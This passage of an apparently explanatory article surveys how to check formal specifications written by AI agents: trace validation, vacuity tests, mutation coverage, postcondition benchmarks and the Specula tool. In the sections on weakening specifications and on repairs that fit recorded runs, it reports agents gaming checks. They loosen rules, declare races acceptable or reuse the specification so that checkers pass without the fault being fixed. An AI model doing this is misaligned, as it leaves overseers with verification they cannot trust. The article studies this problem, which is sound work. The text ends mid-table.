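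The 8.6% figure is also an average over 25 openly available models, some of them very small. The best, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, passed 14 of 26 tasks. The researchers tried GPT-5 only with a simpler prompt, and it passed seven. The 25 open models never passed TLC in the other three setups, but the paper attributes at least 97% of those failures to technical problems such as missing files, so they are weak evidence about the models' ability.

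Some of the same researchers also used TLC's feedback during training. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model with TLC's verdict as the reward, and it solved nine of 30 new problems. They describe this 30% pass rate as about 3.5 times the earlier 8.6%, although the best single model in the earlier study had a higher pass rate on a different set of tasks. They also confirmed that TLC reported a violation when they slightly altered each successful specification's correctness property, which rules out properties that are always true. Neither study measured recall, so a specification could pass even if it left out events that the description mentions.

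## Whether the specification contains the states of the running system

If a system already exists, an agent can write the specification from its code instead of from a document. The specification is then tested for conformance, which means agreement with the code. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) defines conformance using two sets of runs, those the specification allows and those the code can produce. Either set may contain runs that the other lacks.

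TLC cannot find a fault in a run that the code can produce but the specification lacks. Suppose a worker in the job queue's code claims a job in two steps, first reading the job's status and then writing "running". Both workers can read "queued" before either writes, in which case both start the job and the system enters RWW. The agent's two-event specification treats `claim` as a single step, so it never reaches RWW. TLC therefore confirms that at most one worker is working, although both can be working in the code.

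If the specification allows a run that the code can't produce, TLC may report a fault that the system doesn't have. Suppose the code interrupts a busy worker when its time runs out, but the specification's `expire` rule leaves it busy. Eight of the specification's 22 reachable states then never occur in the real system, and the three-step run to RWW is a false alarm. Davis regards this kind of mismatch as less serious, because a correct system doesn't have to do everything its specification permits.

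TLC alone can't detect either problem because it checks only the specification. In *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a specification for the part of the etcd database that keeps copies of the data consistent across servers. The specification satisfied 92% of the properties tested, but it agreed with recorded runs of etcd on only 15% of the actions tracked in the code.

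### Replaying recorded runs

The usual way to compare a specification with running code is trace validation, which has four steps in the version that SIGOPS describes:

1. **Instrument the code.** A programmer or an agent adds statements that write to a log whenever the code completes a step that matters to the specification. Each entry gives the name of the action and the new values of the variables.
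2. **Record runs.** The system runs its tests, often with random delays and failures, and a script merges the logs from different computers in order of time.
3. **Cut the runs into windows.** Each window is a triple: the state before, the action and the state after.
4. **Check each window.** TLC determines whether the specification's rule for that action allows a step from the first state to the second.

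For example, suppose an agent's specification of the job queue has only `claim` and `finish`, but the code also has a time limit. One test might produce this run:

| State before | Action | State after | Does the specification allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QII | A claims the job | RWI | Yes |
| RWI | The time limit expires | QWI | No, it has no such rule |
| QWI | B claims the job | RWW | Yes |
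| RWW | A finishes | DIW | Yes |

The second window exposes a missing event, which neither the completeness test nor TLC could find from the specification alone. But this works only if somebody logs the expiry. A programmer who used the agent's specification to decide what to log would record only claims and finishes, and every window would pass. SysMoBench, a benchmark for specifications written by language models, reduces this risk by having people choose beforehand which actions in the code to track.

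An older form of trace validation replays the whole run from the start, so here it would stop at the second step and leave the rest unchecked. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) shows how to replay a run even when the log omits some variables, by having TLC search for values that would make the run legal. This search can take a lot of computation. For one protocol with 12 participants, TLC explored 74 states when the log was complete, but 2.5 million when it contained only action names. TLC may also find values that make a faulty run look legal, so a pass based on a sparse log is weaker evidence.

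Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, but the code was not always at fault. In one case, the specification did not allow a computer to send a message to itself, but the code did this harmlessly. In others, the code did in one step what the specification did in two. They also describe a real error that the method reliably detects. A coordinator has to wait until every participant is ready, but the code counts "ready" messages instead of checking who sent them. If one participant sends its message twice, the coordinator may go ahead too early. When a window fails, someone has to work out whether to change the code, the specification or the log statements.

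Trace validation also can't detect when a specification allows too much. A specification that allowed any step at any time would pass every window. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tend to repair a failing specification by loosening its rules, so a checker also has to test whether the specification excludes illegal steps.

### Two mistakes in a ZooKeeper specification

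SIGOPS explains two errors in a specification that Claude Sonnet wrote for ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed systems coordinate. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by sending each other votes. Each server keeps a counter for the current election round and includes its round number in every message it sends.

| Situation | What the code does | What the specification does |
|---|---|---|
| A server in round 1 receives a message from round 2 | Moves to round 2, then processes the message | Allows no step |
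| A server receives a new vote from a server that has voted before | Replaces the old vote | Keeps both votes |

The first error comes from the guard on the rule for handling a message:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

`m.electionEpoch` is the round number in the message, and `logicalClock[s]` is the round of the server that receives it. If the message is from round 2 and the server is in round 1, the guard is false, so the rule doesn't apply. In the code, the server first raises its own round to 2, and then the two numbers match. Claude had merged these two steps into one condition. Servers receive messages from a later round in every election, so the specification lacked states that ZooKeeper routinely enters. A reader might not notice the error, because ignoring messages from other rounds sounds like a reasonable precaution.

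The second error is in how the specification stores votes. ZooKeeper's code keeps them in a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote overwrites the old one. Claude wrote a set union instead:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}
```

Suppose there are five servers, so a candidate needs three votes, and only servers 1, 2 and 3 have voted. Servers 1 and 3 voted for server 4, while server 2 voted for server 4 and then changed its vote to server 5. The code has two votes for server 4, but the specification has three because it keeps server 2's first vote. A later rule that counts all the stored votes could then make server 4 the leader, which wouldn't happen in ZooKeeper.

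Trace validation catches both errors. In the first case, the log contains a step that the specification forbids. In the second, the log contains one vote from server 2 after the change, but the specification's rule always leaves two. Trace validation detects the second error only because the rule never allows the correct result. If the rule had let the server either keep or discard the old vote, every window would have passed.

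### Reciting the Raft paper

The SIGOPS article attributes both errors to a habit of writing textbook versions of algorithms. Keeping every vote as evidence, for instance, is common in teaching examples. The team first noticed the habit when Claude's specification of etcd reproduced the one in the appendix of the Raft paper. Raft is an algorithm that servers use to elect a leader and agree on a shared log of operations.

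A specification based on the published algorithm is likely to omit whatever the engineers added. In basic Raft, a server is a follower, a candidate or a leader. In etcd, a server normally passes through a fourth state, PreCandidate, before it becomes a candidate. If a specification had only Raft's three states, TLC could not reveal the omission, because the published algorithm is consistent without PreCandidate.

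The team built SysMoBench to distinguish knowledge of an algorithm from knowledge of a system. It has eleven systems, ranging from a lock in an operating system called Asterinas to ZooKeeper's election code, with between 175 and 5,360 lines of source code each. A language model writes a TLA+ specification of each one, which then goes through four phases. SIGOPS published these results for eleven language models in May 2026:

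| Phase | What it tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the specification compiles | Near 100% for most models |
| Runtime | Whether TLC can run it without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Whether it allows the steps in recorded runs | About 46% on average for leading models |
| Invariants | Whether it satisfies properties that the team supplies | About 41% on average for leading models |

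In the last two phases, a low conformance score shows that the specification omits things the code does, while a violated property often means that the specification enters states the code never enters, although it can also point to a real bug. The models did well on simple locks, but on the larger distributed systems, those whose specifications ran at all typically scored between 10% and 50% in these two phases. The models worked without much feedback, and the team's own agent, Specula, already gets full marks in both phases.

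The benchmark also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. A MongoDB engineer's review on the blog emptysqua.re reproduces the instructions for etcd, which list the message types, server states and actions that the specification must include. They also list what to leave out, such as changes to the group of servers. The reviewer thinks a person with such instructions would be most of the way to a finished specification. This is a significant limitation for finding missing cases, because people have already listed the cases. A high score shows that a model can describe the listed actions accurately, but not that it would have thought of them.

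### MongoDB's two experiments

Engineers had difficulty checking that systems matched their specifications even before AI agents began writing the specifications. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that the database company MongoDB tried two methods on two of its products, and only one method worked.

The first experiment used trace validation on MongoDB's main database server. The engineers chose an existing 345-line TLA+ specification of how servers learn which writes are safely stored on a majority of them. They hoped to check it against hundreds of tests after every change to the code. They stopped after ten weeks of work, having checked runs from five handwritten tests and one randomised test. Only one of the handwritten tests passed. (Davis's 2025 account says that none of the runs ever matched.)

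Recording the state of the server was harder than expected. A log entry has to capture a change before other servers can see it, so the code must hold locks that keep the data from changing while it writes the entry. To avoid deadlocks, threads have to take these locks in a fixed order, say A, B, C. But the code that makes a server the leader already holds A and C, and reading the operations log might require B. Taking B while holding C risks a deadlock, while releasing C first could let other servers see the change too early. Solving this for all the actions took about a month.

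The engineers had also deliberately made the specification differ from the code. They wanted a simple model of how servers learn about safe writes, so in the specification elections happened in a single step and there was never more than one leader. Two leaders can briefly coexist in the real system, but the engineers avoided tests in which this happened, so neither the specification nor the comparison covered those states. They did correct another simplification, in which every server learned of a new election round at the same moment. In total they changed or added 252 lines, which raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

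Trace validation did immediately find a known fault in the code, which included new servers in its majority count before they had finished copying the data. But this mismatch came four steps into a run of more than 2,600, and because the tool replayed whole runs, everything after it went unchecked. Checking the windows separately would have avoided that problem, but recording the state would still have been difficult.

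The second experiment instead generated tests from a specification. The product was a database for mobile phones that let several users edit the same data offline and merged their changes later. MongoDB had rewritten the server's merging code in Go, while the phones still used the original C++ version, so the two had to resolve every conflict identically. Max Hirschhorn wrote a TLA+ translation of the C++ rules for merging changes to lists. TLC then explored every way three users could each make one change to a three-item list, and a program turned each of the 4,913 resulting runs into a test.

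In one simplified test, the list is 1, 2, 3. One user changes the third item to 4 while another deletes the second, and both should end up with 1, 4. The generated tests were far more thorough than the existing ones, as the number of branches they exercised in the merging code shows:

| Tests | Branches exercised, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 |
| About 8 million runs with random inputs | 79 |
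| 4,913 tests generated from the specification | 86 |

TLC crashed because the algorithm looped endlessly when one user swapped two items while another moved one. The C++ code had the same bug. The generated tests all passed after that. The project took one engineer four weeks.

Davis and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to how closely each specification followed the code. Hirschhorn translated his almost line by line from about a thousand lines of code with clear inputs and outputs. The merging code also gives a single result for each input, so if the specification and the code agree on an input, neither has an outcome that the other lacks. The tests therefore checked conformance in both directions for the cases they covered. The database server's behavior depends on timing, and forcing it to follow a chosen run would have required large changes to the code.

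In 2025 Davis still thought trace validation was worthwhile, but said he would do it differently. He would make the specification match the code from the start, fix each difference as soon as it appeared, and model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. Some of his colleagues have since generated tests from a new specification of MongoDB's storage engine. MongoDB is optimistic that once a team has built a system for checking conformance, language models could write the specification.

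### A success at Microsoft

Trace validation worked on a comparable Microsoft system, the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies one of the company's secure cloud storage services. CCF has 63,000 lines of C++ and uses a heavily modified version of Raft. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team brought a specification into line with the code and added trace validation to CCF's routine automated tests.

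A mismatch between the specification and the code can hide a bug, as it did in CCF. A CCF leader keeps a number for each other server, recording how much of the log that server has confirmed. In the specification, this number stayed the same when a server rejected a message, but recorded runs showed that in the code it could go down. After the team changed one line of the specification to match the code, TLC's random simulation found a run of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties. A test based on that run confirmed that the real leader could treat an operation as safely stored when it was not. TLC could not have found this fault in the original specification, which lacked the step that caused it.

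The work took nearly as much effort as MongoDB's failed attempt. Adding the log statements took about a day, partly because the team recorded only small values, such as the length of the log instead of its contents. Getting most of the runs to pass then took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC itself. But a second CCF specification took only about a week, whereas MongoDB had expected each further specification to take nearly as much work as the first. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second CCF specification was simpler and was written with the code in mind. In all, the project found six serious bugs through model checking, simulation and trace validation.

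### Code that no run exercises

Trace validation can only compare the specification with recorded runs of the code. The handwritten tests for MongoDB's merging code exercised 18 of its 86 branches, so runs recorded from those tests would have left 68 branches unchecked. An action may also behave differently in states that the tests never reach. If every recorded `finish` in the job queue starts from RWI or RIW, the windows don't show what the code does when a worker finishes a job that has already gone back to the queue.

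More varied tests help record more of a system's behaviour. When the CCF team extended its specification to cover servers that leave the group, it had to write new tests, and these exposed a serious bug in which servers stopped participating too early. But the reviewer on emptysqua.re knows of no way to estimate how much behaviour remains unrecorded, and so no way to tell how long to keep testing.

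Counting the windows for each action at least shows which actions no test performed. SIGOPS gives an example from Asterinas, whose RwMutex lock lets either several threads read data or one thread change it. A thread can also take an "upgradeable" read lock, which it can later turn into permission to write. In one evaluation, the action for taking this lock had zero windows because none of the recorded runs had used that code, so the evaluation did not test whether the specification's rule for it was right. An earlier version of RwMutex had a bug in the same feature. When a thread released an upgradeable lock, another thread waiting for it might never wake up.

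## Whether the stated properties would reject wrong behaviour

A specification can include every state of the running system and still miss a fault if its properties are too weak. Once the job queue has `expire`, TLC visits RWW, the state in which both workers have the same job. If the only invariant is "the job is queued, running or done", TLC finds no violation in RWW, even though both workers could then do the job. The invariant "at most one worker is working" rejects RWW.

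A set of properties is complete if every behaviour that the system's owners would call wrong violates at least one of them. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would need a list of all wrong behaviours. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* describes two indirect tests. One changes a property and checks whether the model still satisfies it, and the other changes the model and checks whether it still satisfies the properties.

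### Properties that hold for an irrelevant reason

Suppose an agent writes the property "if a worker crashes, the job is eventually done" for the two-event queue. TLC confirms it, but the property holds only vacuously, because no worker in that model ever crashes.

To detect a vacuous pass, a tool replaces part of the property with something harder to satisfy. If "the job is eventually done" is replaced with "false", the whole property becomes "no worker ever crashes". The model satisfies that too, so the part about the job had no effect on the result. Here the vacuous pass reveals a missing case, because whoever wrote the property expected crashes but the model has no `crash` event. Once somebody adds the event, the property fails.

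In a 1997 paper quoted by Ball and Kupferman, Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the environment. Both claims come from experience rather than a controlled count. "Always" seems too strong, since Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results meaningless.

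A property can also pass this test and still be too weak. For example, TLC finds a violation if any one of the three values is removed from "the job is queued, running or done", so every part of the invariant matters. The test that Spencer and colleagues used to rule out always-true properties has the same limit. It accepts the invariant `count \in 0..N` for a counter because changing the 0 to a 1 makes TLC report a violation, and it would accept the job status invariant for the same reason.

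### Breaking the model on purpose

The second test checks the same properties against deliberately broken copies of the model, called mutants. The properties reject a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues at Intel proposed the first measure of this kind in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999). Software testers usually measure coverage as the share of the code that their tests run. That measure is useless here because a model checker visits every state, as Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues point out in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*. They instead count a state as covered if changing a value in it makes a property fail.

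The two-event queue has four reachable states. Suppose the change is to whether one of the workers is working:

- "At most one worker is working" covers RWI and RIW, where a second busy worker would violate it. In QII and DII the change produces only one busy worker, so the invariant still holds.
- "A worker works only while the job is running" covers QII and DII, but not RWI and RIW.

Each invariant covers half the states, and together they cover all four.

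A system may return to the same state many times, so Chockler and colleagues also distinguish a fault that occurs on every visit from one that occurs once. For example, a sensor in a correct system might always read "on". The property "the sensor reads 'on' at some point" rejects a sensor that is permanently off, but accepts a single wrong reading. The property "the reading never changes" rejects the single wrong reading, but a sensor that is permanently off satisfies it.

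A mutant can also change a rule. The table shows how five changes to the two-event queue affect three properties, assuming weak fairness for both events.

| Change | The job is queued, running or done | At most one worker is working | The job is eventually done |
|---|---|---|---|
| `claim` ignores the job's status | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| `claim` leaves the job in the queue | Holds | Fails | Holds |
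| `finish` returns the job to the queue | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| `finish` leaves the worker working | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| `claim` ignores whether the worker is idle | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The first property rejects none of the mutants. The fourth mutant passes all three properties, which shows that one is missing. The property "a worker works only while the job is running" would reject it. The fifth mutant isn't a fault, because nobody is working while the job is queued, so the model has the same four states with or without that guard. No property can reject an equivalent mutant, so somebody has to recognise it and leave it out of the count.

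*HoldSpec* (2026) checks eight invariants and three liveness properties on a TLA+ model of payment holds, the sums a bank reserves when a customer's card is authorised. TLC stops at the first property that fails, so a mutant aimed at one property may violate another first. This happened with two of the three mutants that removed a fairness assumption. The team therefore ran every mutant twice, once with all the properties and once with only its target. Without the second run, a property that never rejects anything can look useful because other properties reject the mutants aimed at it.

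### The properties that agents write

Hillel Wayne's March 2026 article, *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, examines a project with AI-written specifications. One specification, written in Alloy, sets a policy for importing data snapshots. Its rule `canImport` is true if the policy allows unsigned imports or the snapshot is signed. Two assertions are supposed to check the rule: one that a node cannot import an unsigned snapshot if the policy forbids unsigned imports, and the other that it can import a signed snapshot.

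| Policy allows unsigned imports | Snapshot is signed | `canImport` | What the assertions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | True | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | True | True |

Both assertions follow from the definition of `canImport`, so no snapshot or policy could ever violate them. At most, as Wayne says, they check that the author defined `canImport` correctly. They don't even do that fully. If someone deletes the first half of the rule, so that only signed snapshots qualify, both assertions still hold, because neither concerns the third row. (The file also lacks a line it needs to compile, so nobody can have run the check.)

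With a third assertion for the missing row, the assertions would together reject every possible change to the rule, but they would still only repeat it. A more useful property would be that a node never holds an unsigned snapshot while the policy forbids them. This property could fail if the policy changes after an import, but the specification has no steps, so it can't express this case.

The project's TLA+ specification has the same weakness. A single action sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block", and the property requires `decision` to be "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. Wayne calls this kind of property obvious, because it fails when the author has forgotten a guard or an update. Subtle properties fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism or events several steps apart. He thinks most of the value of formal methods comes from subtle properties, and almost every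 AI-written specification he sees lacks them.

That is one expert's impression, but a benchmark supports it. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had language models write specifications from descriptions and ran TLC on the results. The benchmark fixes the names of the properties, but each generated specification defines them, so a model can pass with an empty definition. At first 10.0% of the specifications passed, but only 1.7% did when the run also had to leave its initial state and the property had to be non-trivial. People leave properties out too, and 112 of the benchmark's 403 reference configurations don't name any.

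Wayne also gives a counterexample, in which Cheng Huang got a much stronger property from a language model. The property requires that, in a log of reads and commits to chunks of data, no read returns an older version of a chunk than an earlier commit wrote. It fails if the log shows commits of versions 1 and 2 of a chunk, followed by a read of version 1. The property can relate events any number of steps apart because the log records them all.

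Wayne suggests two explanations: the system already had a complete specification in P, and Huang is an expert. If the second is right, agents will be least useful to users with the least expertise. Liveness seems even harder. Wayne and a client explicitly asked Claude for a good liveness or action property and could not get one. He doesn't know why, and he warns that his article might soon be out of date.

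In Wayne's earlier article, *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), Claude 3.7 reliably turned precise descriptions of properties into TLA+. But when he asked it to think of properties itself, nearly all of them were trivial, uninteresting or too close to the implementation. People may therefore get better results if they state in plain words what must never happen and let the agent write the TLA+.

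### Weakening the specification until it passes

A strong property helps only if the agent doesn't weaken or bypass it when it first fails. In the 2025 article, Wayne reports that when TLC found a race between processes, Claude often proposed to declare races acceptable or to add a constraint that excluded them. Either change would stop TLC from reporting the race but would not prevent it.

In the job queue, the race is the three-step run to RWW. An agent could make TLC pass in two similar ways:

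- It could change the invariant to "at most two workers are working", which is always true of two workers.
- It could let `expire` apply only when nobody is working. The number of reachable states falls from 22 to 14, and the original invariant holds in all of them.

The queue can't tell a crashed worker from a slow one, so no programmer could implement the guard added by the second change, even though the change looks like a real repair. Wayne says the specification has to include the mechanism that prevents the race. For example, the queue could number each claim and accept `finish` only from the latest claim.

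With numbered claims, two workers can be busy at once, so the property "at most one worker is working" still fails. The team would have to replace it with "the queue accepts at most one result for each job". If the job charges a credit card, even that is not enough, because both workers may have charged it before either reports back. A rule that forbids agents to change properties after a failure would therefore block some good repairs. A reviewer needs to see every changed property and every added guard, along with the mechanism that makes the guard true.

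Agents can also satisfy a checker by using the specification as the answer. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes a rule in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and another agent is supposed to independently write a method that follows the same logic. If the method calls the first agent's rule, the two agree automatically and the verifier accepts the result. The paper's main results exclude cases where a search found such calls.

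### Postconditions for ordinary functions

Several recent benchmarks measure completeness for single functions, where wrong behaviour is easier to generate. The property is usually a postcondition, a statement that must be true when the function returns.

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 tasks from 121 open-source Python and Java projects, with about 24 mutants per task on average. Some mutants were made by standard edits, such as changing a comparison, and others by a language model that rewrote a line. The benchmark keeps only mutants that failed the project's own tests. A set of postconditions is correct if the original function never violates it during the tests, and complete if it also rejects every mutant. GPT-5's postconditions were complete for at most 17% of the Python tasks and 43% of the Java tasks. The table gives averages over both languages and three kinds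 of prompt.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Complete in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% | 14% |

Claude's specifications were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often, so ranking the models by correctness alone would reverse the order of the top two.

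One task is to compute the distance between two points. Claude's postconditions required the result to be a decimal number, at least 0, and 0 exactly when the points are the same. In one mutant, the sum of squares starts at 1 instead of 0 whenever the points differ. For the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the mutant returns about 5.1 instead of 5, which satisfies all three postconditions. GPT-5's postconditions also recomputed the distance and compared it with the result, so they rejected the mutant.

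Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 mutants that correct postconditions had failed to reject. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely, which was often just a number or a piece of text. In another 16%, they left out part of an object's state. These gaps concern the function's main purpose, so a reviewer who looks only for edge cases could miss them.

GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions 30% of the time when given both the code and its comment, but 18% of the time when given only the comment, which is closer to specifying software that doesn't exist yet. A model that sees the code can also copy the code's behaviour, including any bugs, into the postcondition.

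Low scores on such benchmarks can come from failed proofs rather than weak specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications for 164 small functions. Each specification had to reject ten wrong outputs and be proved to accept the right output in every test case. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 functions, or 28%. Given specifications written by human experts, the same model could prove that they accepted all the right outputs for only 50 of the 164 functions. Much of the low score is therefore probably due to failed proofs.

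### Locating the weak part

A completeness score shows that a specification is weak without showing where. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, illustrate this with a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it with two parts:

- The precondition, which limits the permitted inputs, requires a character from "A" to "z" in the standard character order.
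- The postcondition says that if the input is a lowercase letter, the result is some capital letter.

The verifier accepts this specification even though its precondition is too strong and its postcondition is too weak. The precondition excludes "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition would allow "a" to become "Q" and doesn't cover capital letters.

FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, scores a specification by the share of mutants that fail verification against it. With 33 mutants, the flawed specification scores 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact postcondition 0.94, which is the highest possible score because two of the mutants are equivalent to the original. The score ranks the three sensibly, but removing the bad precondition, which is half of the problem, raises it only from 0.36 to 0.39. This gives an agent revising the specification little indication of how much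 it has fixed.

Spec-Harness gives four scores instead. It replaces the function's body with a fixed input and output, then uses the verifier to try to prove either that the specification accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If the verifier can prove neither, the case doesn't count.

| What the test supplies | What the specification should do | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| A valid input and its right output | Accept the output | The postcondition is wrong |
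| A valid input and an altered output | Reject the output | The postcondition is too weak |
| A valid input | Accept the input | The precondition is too strong |
| An input on which the function fails | Reject the input | The precondition is too weak |

Misu and colleagues applied these tests to nearly 15,000 specifications that had passed the verifier, most of them written by language models. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition tests, the level the researchers treat as adequate.

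A verifier can approve inadequate specifications. Those written by Houdini, an older template-based tool, passed the verifier on 94% of the tasks in one benchmark, but only 2% were adequate. In about nine-tenths of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, so the postcondition never applied. These specifications passed vacuously, like the property about crashes in a queue without crashes.

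Newer agents do better but still leave many gaps. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (with GPT-6.1 Sol) each worked with and without the four scores as feedback. The final grading used tests the agents had never seen. Each benchmark had 120 tasks.

| Agent | Benchmark | Verified, without → with feedback | Adequate, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
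| Claude Code | FormalBench | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| Codex | FormalBench | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |

All the gains in adequacy are statistically significant except Claude Code's on FormalBench. The verified share fell in three of the four comparisons because stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and each agent could make only ten tool calls per task. A team that tracked only the verified share would conclude that the feedback had made Claude Code worse.

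Spec-Harness's scores are rough: they matched the judgment of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. FormalBench's score exists for 55 of those specifications, and it followed the raters' view of completeness more closely than Spec-Harness's score did. Spec-Harness's advantage is that it shows what to repair. But it gets the correct outputs by running a reference version of the function, so it can't assess a specification for a design that nobody has built.

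### Faults that nobody injected

Every score based on mutants depends on which faults somebody chose to inject. Zhang and Zhai report that their results barely change when they randomly drop a fifth of the mutants. But removing all the mutants made by the language model raises Claude's completeness from 21% to 29%, and removing all those made by standard edits raises it to 23%. Each kind of mutant exposes gaps that the other misses, and a third kind might expose more. The benchmark also leaves out functions whose behaviour its notation can't express, including some that involve concurrency, where Wayne's subtle properties matter most.

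Standard mutants may favour obvious properties. They typically delete a guard or change an assignment, which are the mistakes that Wayne says obvious properties catch. The property about `gadgetDetected` rejects a mutant that sets `decision` to "allow", so it would earn credit in a mutation test even though it can't detect a race.

A property can also miss wrong behaviour when it compares two values that come from the same faulty part. Suppose `finish` adds one to a counter and writes an entry in a log, and the property requires the counter to equal the number of entries. If both workers finish the job, both numbers are 2 and the property holds. It isn't vacuous, because replacing either side with a fixed value would make it fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes this kind of defect and reports finding no definition of vacuity that would detect it. Requiring the counter never to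 exceed 1 would catch the second finish.

Surviving mutants can still help an agent improve its properties. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) feeds them back to a language model, which strengthens its properties for a hardware design. But the mutants in the table above change only `claim` and `finish`. An agent's properties can therefore reject every mutant that introduces a real fault even though the model being checked still has no `crash` event.

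## Agents that write, check and repair specifications of existing code

When a system already exists, an agent can look through its code, tests and bug reports for events such as `crash`, then use recorded runs and a model checker to catch its own mistakes. The fullest test of this approach used Specula, an open-source tool that runs on a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. Specula works without a person writing or reviewing the specification. In July 2026 Cheng and colleagues, most of whom also built SysMoBench, reported results from 48 systems, including MongoDB, etcd and the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs.

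Specula works in six steps:

1. The agent reads the code, tests, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and writes invariants.
2. It writes a reference model that covers all the behaviour the invariants depend on.
3. It derives smaller models from the reference model, each for a scenario that looks risky.
4. It adds log statements to the code, records runs, and repairs the models until they allow every recorded step.
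5. TLC searches the models for violations of the invariants.
6. The agent tries to reproduce each violation in the real code and turns it into a test.

A failure in any of the last three steps can send the agent back to an earlier one.

### Properties with cited evidence

The agent has to cite evidence for each invariant, such as a comment or a past fix. This helps when a system deliberately departs from the algorithm it is based on. In Raft, an entry in the shared log is committed once a majority of servers have saved it to disk. For etcd, the agent wrote an invariant that requires committed entries to be in durable storage. MongoDB also follows Raft, but users can configure it to report an entry as committed when a majority hold it only in memory. The agent found this option in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant:

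```
CommittedInLog ==
  \A s \in Server : commitIndex[s] <= Len(log[s])
```

The symbol `\A` means "for all", and `commitIndex[s]` is the position of the last entry that server `s` treats as committed. The etcd invariant would have raised false alarms about a deliberate choice by MongoDB's engineers.

A citation shows where a property came from, but the formula may still not express it. According to the comment above this formula, a majority of servers have every committed entry in their logs. The formula only compares each server with its own log, so it would hold even if one server committed an entry that no other server had. Another invariant may cover that case.

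About 79% of Specula's invariants concern details of the code, and the rest come from the underlying protocol. The agent cited code or comments for 87% of all the invariants, bug reports and similar discussions for 74%, and documentation or published literature for only 20%. An invariant based on faulty code may simply describe the fault, as can happen when a language model writes a postcondition from a function's code. Bug reports and similar discussions are less likely to cause this problem because they often describe what users or developers considered wrong.

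### What the models leave out

The invariants also determine how detailed the reference model is. One of the systems, Papaya, is a hash map, a data structure that uses a formula called a hash function to choose a slot for each entry. Specula checked that Papaya never loses an entry when several threads change it at once. The model therefore includes each slot's status byte and its pointer to the entry, but leaves out the hash function because no invariant depends on it.

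This keeps the model small, but if the agent never thinks of an invariant, it may also leave out the states and behaviour that could violate it.

The scenario models are smaller still. One covers what happens in the ScyllaDB database when a server loses its right to vote. The agent chose this scenario because developers had fixed the related code several times in inconsistent ways. It found a new bug in which the leader asked only the current voters to confirm a read but also waited for a majority of the previous voters, so the read could stall.

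To make a scenario model, the agent limits or switches off some events, merges several steps into one, or fixes the order of steps. Cheng and colleagues argue that any violation in a scenario model is also a violation in the reference model. But the reference model can have violations that a scenario model lacks. Suppose the agent switches off `crash` in the job queue to study the time limit. The number of reachable states falls from 22 to 10. TLC still finds RWW, with both workers on one job, but it can no longer find QCC, with both workers crashed. TLC can therefore miss a case if the agent never chooses a scenario that contains it.

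### A repair that fitted the recorded runs

In Specula, the agent does the work that trace validation (step 4) used to require people to do by hand, such as the log processing that Helwer complains about in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*. The agent had to correct its log statements in 33 of the 48 systems.

The agent also had to repair its model for all 48 systems, and some of its repairs were wrong. When a model does not allow a step in a recorded run, the easiest repair is to loosen a rule until the run passes. For example, a rule that lets a server vote for any candidate allows every recorded election, but it also allows votes that the code would reject. Cheng and colleagues call such repairs overfitted.

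Their main example comes from the version of Raft in Kudu, a data storage system. The leader sends log entries to the other servers, its followers. To make a recorded run pass, the agent wrote a rule that a follower always replaces the end of its log with the entries it receives. Under the correct rule, a follower removes existing entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

Suppose a follower has entries 1, 2 and 3, all committed, and an old message that contains only entry 2 arrives late:

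| Rule | What the follower does | Resulting log |
|---|---|---|
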